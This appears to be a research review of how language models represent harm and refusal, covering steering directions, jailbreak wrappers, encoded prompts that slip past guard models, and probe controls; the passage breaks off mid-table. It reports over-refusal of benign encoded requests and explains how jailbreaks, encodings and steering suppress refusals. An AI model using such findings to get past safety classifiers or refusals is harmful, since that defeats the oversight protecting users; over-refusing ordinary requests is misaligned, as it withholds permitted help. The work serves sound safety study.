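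Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the markers in between. Only the last instruction token separated both kinds of prompt by harm in all three models. The token before it has access to nearly the whole request, so one might expect a signal about meaning there too. Its absence could mean that the final token's identity matters, or that models collect information about a request at its end.

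Zhao and colleagues computed two steering vectors, a "harmfulness direction" at the last instruction token and a "refusal direction" at the last marker. Both came largely from the same prompts, which were harmful requests that the model refused, taken from AdvBench and JailbreakBench (another collection of harmful requests), and harmless requests that it accepted. The two vectors therefore differ mainly because the researchers measured them at different tokens. Harm and refusal coincide in these prompts, so the vectors' names have to be justified by what the vectors do.

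The researchers then added each direction to every token of harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal alone is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse.

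The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues consider this low because the activations of refused prompts had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted prompts had an average of −0.14. But those figures compare activations with a direction, so a better reference would be the cosine between two directions computed from separate halves of the prompts at one position, and the cosine between random directions across the two positions.

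### Harmfulness directions for different kinds of harm

The choice of harmful prompts also matters. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

The difference was tested by asking the model whether requests in this category could cause harm, while subtracting a harmfulness direction from its activations. With the category's own direction subtracted, the model answered "No" to every request at the best layer. It answered "No" to 32% with the direction for political campaigning and to 52% with the average over all categories. But the direction for adult content worked as well as the category's own.

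Zhao and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of harm differently. The refusal directions, computed from the same prompts, were much more alike across categories, so the categories differ more at the end of the instruction than at the end of the template. But the categories also differ in vocabulary and topic. Researchers would need harmless control prompts on the same topics to tell whether the directions reflect the kind of harm or the subject matter.

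The harmfulness scores were also much less accurate on some held-out prompts than the averages suggest. Zhao and colleagues used the scores as a detector, after adding some accepted harmful prompts and more refused ones to the harmful group. The detector correctly classified 79 to 100% of the refused harmless prompts. It detected 94% of the accepted harmful prompts in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2.

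In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the detector found 20–53% of harmful comments, depending on the category, in a collection OpenAI published for testing content moderation. Adding a few examples from the same collection, such as 50, to the harmful group raised this to 83–96%. But the test included only harmful comments, and the researchers added no harmless comments to the other group. The detector may therefore have learned to distinguish comments from instructions, in which case it would also flag harmless comments.

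### A question that reverses the answers

Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a task in which a harmful request should get an agreeable answer. They put a request into a prompt and asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding a direction that makes it seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model decline should leave the answer at "No".

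The table summarises the results for Qwen2. Llama 3 gave similar results with a reworded question.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Many answers change to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Answers mostly stay "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Answers tend towards "Certainly" |
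| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Answers change to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Answers mostly stay "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction can't simply be a refusal direction, because here it made the model say "Certainly". It also can't encode only punctuation, because that would hardly change a model's answer about harm. It could still encode some punctuation along with harm.

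The two rows in which the refusal direction had little effect are weaker evidence, because in both, a push towards or away from declining favours the answer the model was already giving. That push could hide any change in the model's judgement of harm. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests is more informative, because it moved the answers towards "Certainly", whereas subtracting a harm signal should have left them at "No". So the refusal direction evidently affects whether the model agrees or declines, but it could still have a smaller effect on judged harm. Researchers could test this by asking the model to choose between two neutral letters and alternating which letter means "harmful".

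The comparison changed both the direction and the tokens it was added to. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template markers, because it had almost no effect in Qwen2 when added to the instruction alone. So the two directions have opposite effects only when they are added to different tokens; when they are added to the same tokens, one changes the answers and the other does almost nothing.

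Reblitz-Richardson repeated part of this test on newer models. Steering along a harm direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 23% at first, but none in a later run that compared it with random directions of equal length. In that run, it pushed the answers towards "safe" instead. This failure makes it less certain that Zhao and colleagues' result holds for other models, but it doesn't refute the result, because they used different models.

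### Kwon's withdrawn claim

Kwon also found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in the deep layers of a model run on XSTest. Kwon first took this as proof that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but withdrew the claim after the two-by-two experiment showed that refusal depended mainly on harm. The cosine was low because the refused group contained many harmless XSTest prompts that the model had refused because of their wording, so the "refusal direction" partly represented alarming words.

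A version of the invented model without the refusal component w shows how this can happen. Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of each with the trigger word, and suppose that the model refuses all the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones with the word. The harm direction is exactly u. Two thirds of the 150 refused prompts are harmful and two thirds contain the word, while the 50 accepted prompts are neither harmful nor contain it. The refusal direction is therefore

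⅔u + ⅔v

Its cosine with u is 1/√(1 + |v|²). When v has length 2, the cosine is 0.45, so the two directions are 63 degrees apart even though the model has no separate refusal feature.

Over-refusal alone could lower the cosine to 0.1 only if v were about ten times as long as u. Kwon's explanation is therefore plausible but may be incomplete. In deep layers, the model is also computing its reply, so the activations probably contain information about the wording of a refusal that has little to do with the prompt.

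Kwon was right that the low cosine didn't prove that harmfulness and refusal have separate representations. But the two-by-two experiment can't establish that they share one, because it counts refusals and doesn't measure directions. A model could base its refusals entirely on whether a request is harmful and still represent the decision to refuse along a different direction. Zhao and colleagues' argument for separate representations is therefore compatible with Kwon's finding that harm is the main cause of refusal.

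Kwon's specific criticism doesn't apply to Zhao and colleagues' causal test. They used the refused XSTest prompts only for testing, so over-refusals couldn't have shaped their refusal direction, and the test with the reversed answers doesn't depend on a cosine. The more general concern about wording does apply to their vectors, because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. Steering at unequal places and the choice of answer words are separate weaknesses of the test.

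Kwon then looked for a refusal direction with harm held fixed, by comparing two groups of harmful prompts. In the earlier test with a weakened jailbreak, Qwen2.5 1.5B had refused the 41 prompts in one group and answered the 29 in the other. The difference in means between the groups had a cosine of only 0.06 with the harm direction. But it predicted refusal barely better than the harm direction did, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.64, and steering along it under the full-strength jailbreak restored no refusals.

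A probe on the whole activation reached an AUROC of about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over several directions in this model, though in SmolLM2 a single direction did as well as the full probe. With 41 and 29 prompts, random error could explain much of both the low cosine and the failure to steer, so this experiment doesn't settle whether a single refusal direction exists.

### Request twins and a ladder of severity

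Reblitz-Richardson computed a harm direction from "request twins", each a harmful request paired with a similarly worded harmless one. In one printed pair, the harmful request is for help to "embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught", and the harmless one is for help to "handle my employer's funds honestly and keep clean records". Reblitz-Richardson notes that the printed examples are schematic, not quoted from the data, so the wording of the real twins may match more or less closely than it does in the printed ones.

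The two requests share 8 of 19 distinct words, if "employer" and "employer's" count as one, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.42. The other printed pair scores 0.40. Son and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5 on this measure for their controls, which both pairs would fail. Both harmless requests also contain an adverb of good conduct, "honestly" in one and "safely" in the other. If many of the real harmless twins contain such adverbs, a word-count classifier could identify them from the adverbs alone.

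The printed twins have two advantages over AdvBench and Alpaca. Both requests in each pair are instructions on a related subject. Both also end in a full stop, so they share the same last instruction token, which is where Reblitz-Richardson measured the harm direction.

Reblitz-Richardson also used the twins for activation patching in OLMo 3 7B, copying activations from one twin's run into the other's and measuring how far this moved the model along its refusal direction. Copying only the part along the harm direction produced 33% of the full effect, pooled over 42 twins. Copying only the part along 16 directions that represent moral content more broadly produced 24%. The same 16 directions produced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements.

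Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and not on moral content in general. However, a test of the gap between refusal and judgement, using a smaller set of moral directions, gave a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The harm direction also leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained. Since the twin prompts differ in wording as well as in harm, wording could account for some of the remainder, and measuring how much would require more closely matched twins.

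The severity ladder extends the twins to five levels. In the printed example, the requests progress from planning a monthly budget to avoiding a bank fee, keeping deposits below a reporting threshold, hiding income from the tax authority and finally laundering money. Only the opening "Help me" appears in all five requests, and neighbouring levels have Jaccard similarities between 0.09 and 0.22, although Reblitz-Richardson describes the wording as matched as closely as possible. The last request also contains the word "illegal". Severity, topic and alarming wording change together here, so a rising refusal rate wouldn't show which of them the model responds to.

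OLMo's refusal rate stayed low across the ladder's five levels, at 0, 17, 0, 17 and 17%. Llama 3.1 8B refused enough requests for a further experiment, which used 36 finely graded twins that it refused about half the time. Patching in harmful content at layer 16 clearly moved the model towards refusal. Patching it out had no detectable effect at layer 16, but did have an effect at layers 8 to 14. Reblitz-Richardson infers that whether Llama refuses is determined before layer 16. A difference in means can't reveal this asymmetry between patching in and patching out, because the vector from harmful to harmless is the vector from harmless to harmful with its sign reversed.

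Llama's refusals also appeared to depend on more than harm. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction. To check whether the moral directions represented only harm, Reblitz-Richardson computed four directions from 30 pairs of severity-ladder requests. These four directions covered 21% of the moral content that affected refusal, compared with 24% for four directions from pairs that differed in sentiment. Either harm makes up only a small part of that moral content, or the severity-ladder pairs differ in too much besides severity to give good harm directions.

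### What close matching costs

Closer matching removes confounds, but it can also remove something that the model uses. Suppose that activations have a harm part u and a topic part s, such as "about crime", both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that the model's tendency to refuse is

R(h) = (u + s) · h

so that topic contributes as much as harm. A harmful request about crime has activation u + s, a harmless question about crime has s, and an ordinary harmless request has 0.

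Comparing the harmful request with the ordinary one gives the direction u + s. Comparing it with the harmless question about crime gives u alone, because the topic cancels:

(u + s) − s = u

The refusal direction computed with matched comparison prompts aligns more closely with the harm component (cosine of 1) than the direction computed with unmatched prompts (0.71), but the matched direction has less effect on refusal.

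| Activation | Tendency to refuse |
|---|---|
| Harmful request about crime | 2 |
| The same, with the matched direction removed | 1 |
| The same, with the unmatched direction removed | 0 |
| Ordinary harmless request | 0 |
| The same, with the matched direction added | 1 |
| The same, with the unmatched direction added | 2 |

When adding the matched direction, a researcher can double it to make up for the loss. Doubling doesn't help with removal, which deletes everything along the direction whatever its length, and here removal leaves the topic part untouched.

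Whether this changes behaviour depends on the model's refusal threshold. If the model refuses above 1.5, removing the matched direction still stops the refusal. If it refuses above 0.5, the refusal remains, but the model would also refuse the harmless question about crime. In the additive model, removing the matched direction makes the harmful request's activation identical to its substitute's, so the model should treat the two alike. If a model answers the substitutes but still refuses the harmful requests after the removal, the topic part that matching cancelled can't fully explain the refusal. The harm part might differ between topics, or the direction might be poorly estimated. A matched difference is usually shorter than an unmatched one, so the same random error distorts it more, although pairing the prompts also cancels some of the error.

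In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) reports that directions from topic-matched prompts had almost no effect on refusal in one small model. But the directions that Son and colleagues derived with matched controls generally increased refusals, so close matching doesn't always make a direction ineffective.

We therefore can't conclude that a model ignores harm because the matched direction has a weak effect, or that it relies on harm because the unmatched direction has a strong one. The difference between the two directions can help separate the effects of harm and topic. In the invented model, subtracting the matched direction from the unmatched one leaves s. If adding s alone makes a model refuse harmless requests, topic contributes to refusal and partly explains why the unmatched direction has a stronger effect.

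## How can a jailbreak's effect on harm be separated from the effect of its wording?

A jailbreak wrapper is the text or encoding that a jailbreak puts around a request. It is often much longer than the request and has its own vocabulary, register and final token. Wrapping a request therefore changes a model's activations even if the wrapper has no special effect on how the model represents harm. To measure how much of the change concerns harm, a researcher also has to wrap a harmless request and compare the two changes.

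### The four-cell design

The design uses harmful and benign requests, each plain and inside the same wrapper. Ideally, every benign request is a matched substitute for one of the harmful ones. The researcher measures the same quantity in all four cells, such as a score along a harmfulness direction or a refusal rate, and calculates the difference in differences:

D = (wrapped harmful − plain harmful) − (wrapped benign − plain benign)

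The first bracket contains everything the wrapper does to a harmful request, and the second contains what it does to a benign one. Any effect that is the same for both cancels. Rearranging the terms gives

D = (wrapped harmful − wrapped benign) − (plain harmful − plain benign)

so D is also the change in the gap between harmful and benign requests. It is an interaction, like the one between harm and trigger words in Kwon's experiment.

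Suppose a harmful request has a harmfulness score of 4.0 when plain and 2.5 when wrapped. The table shows two possible results for the benign request.

| Request | Plain | Wrapped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign, case A | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign, case B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The harmful request's score drops by 1.5 in both cases, but only case B is evidence of an effect specific to harm. In case A, the benign request's score drops just as far, so D is −1.5 − (−1.5) = 0 and the gap between the two requests stays at 3.0. In case B, the benign score doesn't change, so D is −1.5 and the gap shrinks from 3.0 to 1.5.

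A uniform shift can still make a jailbreak succeed. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3.0, it refuses the plain harmful request and answers the wrapped one in both case A and case B. D = 0 therefore means that the model still separates harmful from benign requests as well as before, but the refusal threshold is in the wrong place for wrapped prompts. The harmfulness score can still be relevant to the jailbreak.

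D is less precise than a comparison between two cells because it uses more cells. With equal numbers of unrelated prompts in every cell, its standard error is √2 times as large, so the same precision requires twice as many prompts per cell. Using the same requests in plain and wrapped form recovers some of the lost precision, because differences between requests largely cancel.

### Lower harmfulness scores under jailbreaks

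Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether jailbreaks make requests seem less harmful to a model. They combined 352 harmful requests with 26 types of jailbreak and studied seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference in mean activations, at the last instruction token, between harmful requests and harmless ChatGPT rewrites that keep most of the words and the sentence structure. These two sets of prompts match much more closely than AdvBench and Alpaca do.

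They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations of successful jailbreak prompts. In most of the models, the cosine at the end of the instruction was lower with the jailbreak than without it. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But jailbreaks that caused larger drops didn't clearly succeed more often. One type, which places the request among poetry-writing tasks, caused one of the largest drops but succeeded with only 33% of the requests in Vicuna 13B, while two other types succeeded with more than 90% in that model.

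The main comparison is between plain and wrapped harmful requests. Plain benign requests help define the harmfulness direction, but wrapped benign requests are not included. The result therefore corresponds to the first bracket of D, and a decrease in that bracket is consistent with both case A and case B.

Case A is a serious possibility because of where the measurement was taken. In the two jailbreak types with the largest falls, harmless tasks follow the harmful request, so the last instruction token belongs to a harmless task. A benign request in the same wrapper would end in the same words and show how much of the fall comes from that ending. Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all instruction tokens and reached similar conclusions, but the falls were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

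An activation's cosine similarity with the harm direction can fall even when its harm part is unchanged, because cosine similarity also depends on the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has a harm part of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 4 at right angles to it. Its total length is 5, so its cosine with the harm direction is 3/5 = 0.6. If a wrapper doubles the unrelated part to 8 and leaves the harm part at 3, the cosine falls to 3/√73 ≈ 0.35.

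Even the four-cell design would give the wrong answer here if it used cosines. A benign request with no harm part has a cosine of 0 both plain and wrapped, so D would be 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25, which looks like an effect specific to harm. With dot products along the harm direction, the harmful request scores 3 and the benign one scores 0, whether plain or wrapped, so D is 0. The lower cosine may still reflect a weaker harm signal inside the model, since many language models rescale activations before each processing step, and a larger unrelated part then shrinks the harm part. But that would happen because extra content dilutes the signal, not because the wrapper makes the request seem harmless.

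Ball and colleagues also have causal evidence. For each jailbreak type, they averaged the difference in the model's activations between wrapped and plain versions of the same harmful requests to get a "jailbreak vector". Subtracting this vector while the model ran undid most jailbreaks, including those of other types. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the success rate on jailbreaks that had previously worked fell from 100% to an average of 0 to 14%, depending on the vector. With random vectors of equal length, it fell only to 57 to 71%.

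Ball and colleagues tested the role of harmfulness by removing the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along the harmfulness direction. The remaining vectors were much worse at undoing jailbreaks in most models. The average jailbreak success rate after steering rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% in Llama 2 13B, but only from 5% to 7% in MPT 7B. They conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism in nearly all the models, though not the only one.

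This result shows that raising the harmfulness score helps to restore refusal, but not whether the jailbreak had lowered that score only for harmful requests. In the invented example, adding 1.5 to the wrapped harmful request's score brings it back to 4.0, above the threshold, in both cases. In the first preprint, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) report that Vicuna 13B still answered harmless questions with jailbreak vectors subtracted, but those questions had no wrapper.

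Their collection of jailbreaks includes another useful control. One type, which gives the model a list of rules for its reply, succeeded with 84% of the requests in Vicuna 13B. A near copy with the rules reversed succeeded with 5%. Comparing harmfulness scores under the two versions would keep most of the wrapper's wording and length the same. If only the effective version lowered the score, length and general style could not explain the drop.

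### A "jailbreak concept" and a "toxic concept"

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue instead in *JBShield* that models do recognise harm inside jailbreak prompts, and that a jailbreak succeeds by activating a separate "jailbreak concept" that pushes the model towards compliance. Their defence flags a prompt as a jailbreak if it activates both the harm concept and the jailbreak concept.

They derived a "toxic concept" by pairing harmful prompts at random with Alpaca prompts. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, then took the one direction that best accounts for the differences across all pairs. They derived the jailbreak concept in the same way, from jailbreak prompts paired with plain harmful ones. They note that ideal pairs would differ in a single concept, but consider such pairs hard to obtain from real datasets.

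The four cells make it easier to see what these directions contain. Let u be the effect of harm, w the effect that the wrapper has on any request, and i the additional effect it has on harmful ones. Leaving aside the other differences between the prompt collections, the comparisons give:

| Comparison | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus plain benign | u |
| Wrapped harmful minus plain benign | u + w + i |
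| Wrapped harmful minus plain harmful | w + i |
| Wrapped benign minus plain benign | w |
| Difference in differences | i |

The evidence that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts comes from the second row, and the jailbreak concept comes from the third. Both contain w, so a researcher can't tell from the jailbreak concept alone whether it represents something that overrides harm or just the wrapper's presence.

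Zhang and colleagues interpreted their directions by listing the words that each one would make a model most likely to produce. In Mistral 7B, the toxic concepts from plain harmful prompts and from some kinds of jailbreak prompt both gave words like "caution" and "warning", which supports their claim. But the toxic and jailbreak concepts both gave "decode" for prompts in the Base64 encoding, and both gave "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, a role-playing attack. These last words describe the wrapper, as expected if both directions contain w.

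Unlike Ball and colleagues, the JBShield team ran wrapped benign prompts, though only for AutoDAN and only to test their detector. They replaced the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with benign content and counted how often the detector still found the toxic concept. The table compares the result with the detector's accuracy in the standard test, which mixes AutoDAN jailbreaks with plain Alpaca prompts.

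| Model | Accuracy in the standard test | Wrapped benign prompts with "toxic" detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 692 of 850 (81%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 97% | 79 of 850 (9%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 686 of 850 (81%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 23 of 850 (3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 57 of 850 (7%) |

The standard test gives nearly the same accuracy for all five models, but their results on the wrapped benign prompts differ widely. In three models, the toxic concept seldom appears without harmful content, but in Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, the AutoDAN wrapper alone is usually enough to activate it. Zhang and colleagues call this a slight decline and leave it to future work. For these two models, however, it undermines the claim that the toxic concept in AutoDAN prompts reflects a harmful request.

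Jailbreak wrappers often include an instruction to ignore the model's rules, which the model may treat as a sign of bad intent whatever the request is. The detector would then be right to react to the wrapper, but its reaction wouldn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful. A further cell could help, using a wrapper of similar length and style that contains no instruction to break rules.

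The defence also changes the activations of prompts it flags, by adding the toxic concept and subtracting the jailbreak concept. This lowered the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 61% to 2%. The rate rose to 12% without the toxic concept and to 13% without the jailbreak concept, so both directions affect behaviour. However, a direction that mainly represents the wrapper could also have this effect. The detector test suggests that the defence would also alter many wrapped benign prompts in Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. The refusal rate on such prompts would show whether the defence blocks harm or the wrapper.

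### Why success probes need unseen attack types

Some researchers train probes on jailbreak prompts to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. Every prompt is a harmful request in a jailbreak wrapper, so neither harm nor the presence of a wrapper can predict the label. But the type of wrapper can, because some types succeed far more often than others.

In Ball and colleagues' study, the type of jailbreak wrapper alone predicts success fairly well. For Vicuna 13B, they list 25 jailbreak types, each tried on the same 352 requests, with success rates from 3% to 97%. A rule that predicts success for types that succeed more than half the time, and failure for the rest, would be right in about 85% of cases without using the request at all. Always predicting failure would be right in only 58%. A probe could easily learn to predict success from the wrapper's type, since Ball and colleagues found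 in their preprint that activations cluster by jailbreak type.

To expose this shortcut, the researcher has to hold out whole attack types. As with AdvBench and Alpaca, holding out requests isn't enough. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues (2024) held out attack methods from a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods. Their probes predicted success accurately for methods in the training data but often transferred poorly to the others. A high score on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a general cause of jailbreak success.

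This can be true even though some jailbreak vectors undo other types of jailbreak. A vector that pushes the model towards refusal can stop an attack regardless of how the attack works, but a predictor has to detect what made a particular attack succeed, which may differ between methods.

Testing a detector on unseen attack types doesn't replace testing it on benign prompts in jailbreak wrappers. The JBShield detector transferred well between most attacks on Mistral 7B, usually with an accuracy above 84%. The exception was an indirect attack called Puzzler, where accuracy was around 75% but the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was below 0.2. The benign prompts in this test had no wrappers, so the detector could have done well on the other attacks by reacting to wrappers in general.

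### Refusal of encoded benign prompts

Some wrappers encode the request instead of surrounding it with a story or a set of rules. Researchers usually test such attacks by sending encoded harmful requests and counting refusals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, also sent encoded benign requests. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and its 100 benign requests on the same themes.

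Zhang and colleagues' main encoding, homoglyph substitution, replaces some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The prompt also includes a notice that the text is encoded, so it differs from the plain prompt in two ways. To separate the effects of these differences, they added a condition with the same notice but ordinary letters. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign requests that each model refused, with the gap between them in brackets.

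| Model | Plain: harmful / benign | Announcement only | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 (83) | 99 / 83 (16) | 98 / 99 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 (82) | 92 / 12 (80) | 88 / 33 (55) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 (80) | 98 / 46 (52) | 93 / 50 (43) |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 (36) | 60 / 12 (48) | 91 / 64 (27) |

Testing only harmful encoded prompts could make all four models look safe, because they refuse 88 to 98% of them. Llama refuses everything in this format, including benign requests, while Qwen still answers two thirds of the benign requests. D is −84 percentage points for Llama and −27 for Qwen. In a separate run, Llama's gap fell from 82 points to exactly 0.

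Most of Llama's loss comes from the announcement, which narrows the gap by 67 points before any letters change. Changing the letters narrows it by another 17. In Qwen, the announcement narrows the gap by only 2 points and the letter changes narrow it by 25. In Mistral, the announcement widens the gap by 12 points and the letter changes narrow it by 21, although the total change is too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing only plain and encoded prompts would have made all of these changes look like effects of the encoding.

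The models could have refused more encoded benign requests because they understood fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking the models to decode and restate the prompts. For homoglyphs, success rates on benign and harmful prompts differed by at most 2 percentage points in three models and by 10 in Tülu. The benign and harmful requests also differ in length by 12 characters on average, but matching them on length changed the gap by at most 2.4 points.

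Equal refusal rates for harmful and benign encoded prompts still don't prove that Llama ignores harm in them, because rates this close to 100% can hide a difference, as Kwon's rates of 100% can. The same increase in odds that raised benign refusals from 10% to 99% would raise harmful refusals from 93% to 99.99%. The two harmful prompts that Llama was recorded as not refusing in this run could be errors by the language model that judged the replies, which missed about 5% of refusals in a check.

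Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate this ceiling effect from a real loss of sensitivity. But the ceiling is a less convincing explanation for Qwen and Tülu. The odds of refusing a benign request rose about fourfold in Qwen and fivefold in Tülu. Similar increases for harmful requests would have raised refusals to 98 and 99%, but the rates fell slightly, to 88 and 93%. Harm thus seems to have less influence on refusal in these models when the prompt is encoded.

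The study's "refusals" also include more than explicit refusals, because the judge counted replies that merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two other language models relabelled a sample of replies and put 63% and 49% of the judged refusals in this category. Many of the "refusals" may therefore be failures to engage with the request rather than refusals to comply, although leaving out the replies that repeat the prompt barely changes the gaps for homoglyphs.

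The result also depends on the encoding. With a second encoding, which uses bold letters from a mathematical alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts and 41% of benign ones, a gap of 18 points compared with 0 for the first encoding. Qwen's gap with the second encoding was 77 points, close to its gap for plain prompts.

Zhang and colleagues withdrew a claim about training after adding the plain prompts that their comparison lacked. They had first tested three successive training stages of Tülu on encoded prompts only. Refusals of encoded benign requests fell from 79% to 48% over the stages, which they took as a sign that training gradually undid the effect of the encoding. When they added plain prompts, they found that refusals of plain benign requests had also fallen, from 45% to 16%. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and benign requests grew from 20 to 46 points for encoded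 prompts and from 55 to 80 for plain ones, so encoding still reduced the gap by about 35 points.

### The withdrawn probe

Refusal rates can't show whether a model still represents an encoded prompt as harmful. Harmfulness and refusal can have separate directions, so a wrapper might affect only refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by fitting a harm direction on plain prompts and applying it to the encoded versions. It separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in all four models.

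However, the direction was fitted to plain versions of the test prompts. If a model can decode an encoded prompt, its activation on that prompt will resemble its activation on the plain version, so the probe can reproduce the label it learned for the plain version. With 200 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can learn almost any labels. Even if a researcher assigned the labels at random, so that they had nothing to do with harm, the probe could recover many of them from the encoded prompts.

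When Zhang and colleagues tested the direction on held-out prompts, the AUROC dropped to between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than for new plain prompts in each model. They withdrew the analysis. The remaining figures are slight evidence that encoding weakens the harm signal without erasing it, but the researchers don't claim this, and their experiment has no causal test.

### From 17 readable encodings to 3

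Many of the same researchers studied this problem again in guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts safe or unsafe. When a guard lets an encoded harmful prompt through, it may have failed to decode the content, or it may have represented the harm and still returned "safe". In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by probing the activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They fitted each probe on plain JailbreakBench prompts and tested it on 19 encodings.

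The first check was an ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the harmful and benign labels many times and compares the probe's performance on the real labels with its performance on the shuffled ones. By this test, the probe could detect harm in 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard. Three further checks ruled out most of those 17.

| Check, added to those above | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
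|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Length-matched null | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
| Item-level holdout | 3 | 4 |

The length-matched null shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. The shuffled data keep the length difference between harmful and benign prompts, so a probe that only detects length no longer outperforms the null. This check alone reduced the 17 encodings to 6. An encoding usually preserves which prompts are longer, so a length cue in plain text carries over to the encoded versions.

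The control floor is the probe's score on encodings that the guard's base model can't decode at all. This score shows how well the probe does without any readable content, so a genuine result has to exceed it by a margin. The result for a simple letter-shift cipher in Llama Guard failed this control. The probe results had suggested that the guard recognised harm in 77% of the harmful prompts and blocked none of them, the largest effect in the first analysis, but the base model couldn't decode the cipher.

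The base model could decode only 7 of the 19 encodings, so at least 10 of the 17 that passed the permutation test were probably false positives. This assumes that the guard can't read encodings that its base model can't.

The item-level holdout addresses the flaw that invalidated the earlier probe. Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on half of the plain prompts, tested it on encoded versions of the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and another encoding in Llama Guard missed the cutoff by a thousandth. The control floor could not have caught this problem because it comes from unreadable encodings, and a probe can recognise a familiar prompt only if the encoding is readable.

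Three encodings remain for Llama Guard. One only reorders the words, so the researchers treat it as a control. The other two are homoglyphs and invisible characters between the letters. The held-out AUROC is 0.845 for homoglyphs and 0.935 for plain prompts, which suggests that much of the information survives the homoglyph encoding. However, none of the checks in the table tests for vocabulary, and the benign prompts match the harmful ones only by theme.

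With invisible characters, Llama Guard represented the harm but returned "safe" for about 8 of 100 harmful prompts, and WildGuard did so for about 7. With a probe trained on the same prompts, these figures were 17 and 23. The check failed for most of the other encodings, so the probe can't measure whether the guard represents the content in those cases. The failure isn't evidence that the guard doesn't represent it, since the information could be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe misses.

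A control that put benign requests in the jailbreak's wrapper removed one more result. For an encoding that adds accent-like marks to letters, WildGuard seemed to recognise harm but let 56 of 100 harmful prompts through. It blocked only 25 of the encoded harmful prompts, compared with 44 of 100 benign requests that had the wrapper's announcement but ordinary letters. It also blocked 45 of the benign requests without the announcement, so the high rate reflects the guard's usual over-blocking rather than a response to the wrapper. When a guard blocks harmless prompts more often than attack prompts, its block rate is weak evidence of whether it acts on harm.

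### Context and the meaning of harmless words

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) claims that context can overwrite a model's representation of a harmless word with that of a harmful one. Wang found that temporary redefinitions can also change how a model processes harmless words. To test whether the overwriting is specific to harm, researchers would use equally strong context to shift one harmless word towards another and check whether its representation moves as far. If it does, the overwriting reflects a general ability to adopt new meanings and is not specific to harm.

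## What must patching and steering experiments be compared with?

To find out whether an internal signal causes refusal, researchers have to change it and see what the model does. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt, called the donor, while steering adds a chosen vector. If either intervention makes a jailbroken model refuse again, it may have restored a harm signal, but the refusal may also come from information about the donor's words in the patched activation, or from the disruption that any large change to an activation can cause to the text the model was writing.

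### Four possible donors

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to install a hidden camera in a tenant's flat, and a researcher copies activations from a plain prompt into that run. Whether the model then refuses depends on what the patch really does, as the invented example below shows.

| Donor prompt | The patch restores harm | The patch restores the words "hidden camera" | Any disruption causes refusal |
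|---|---|---|---|
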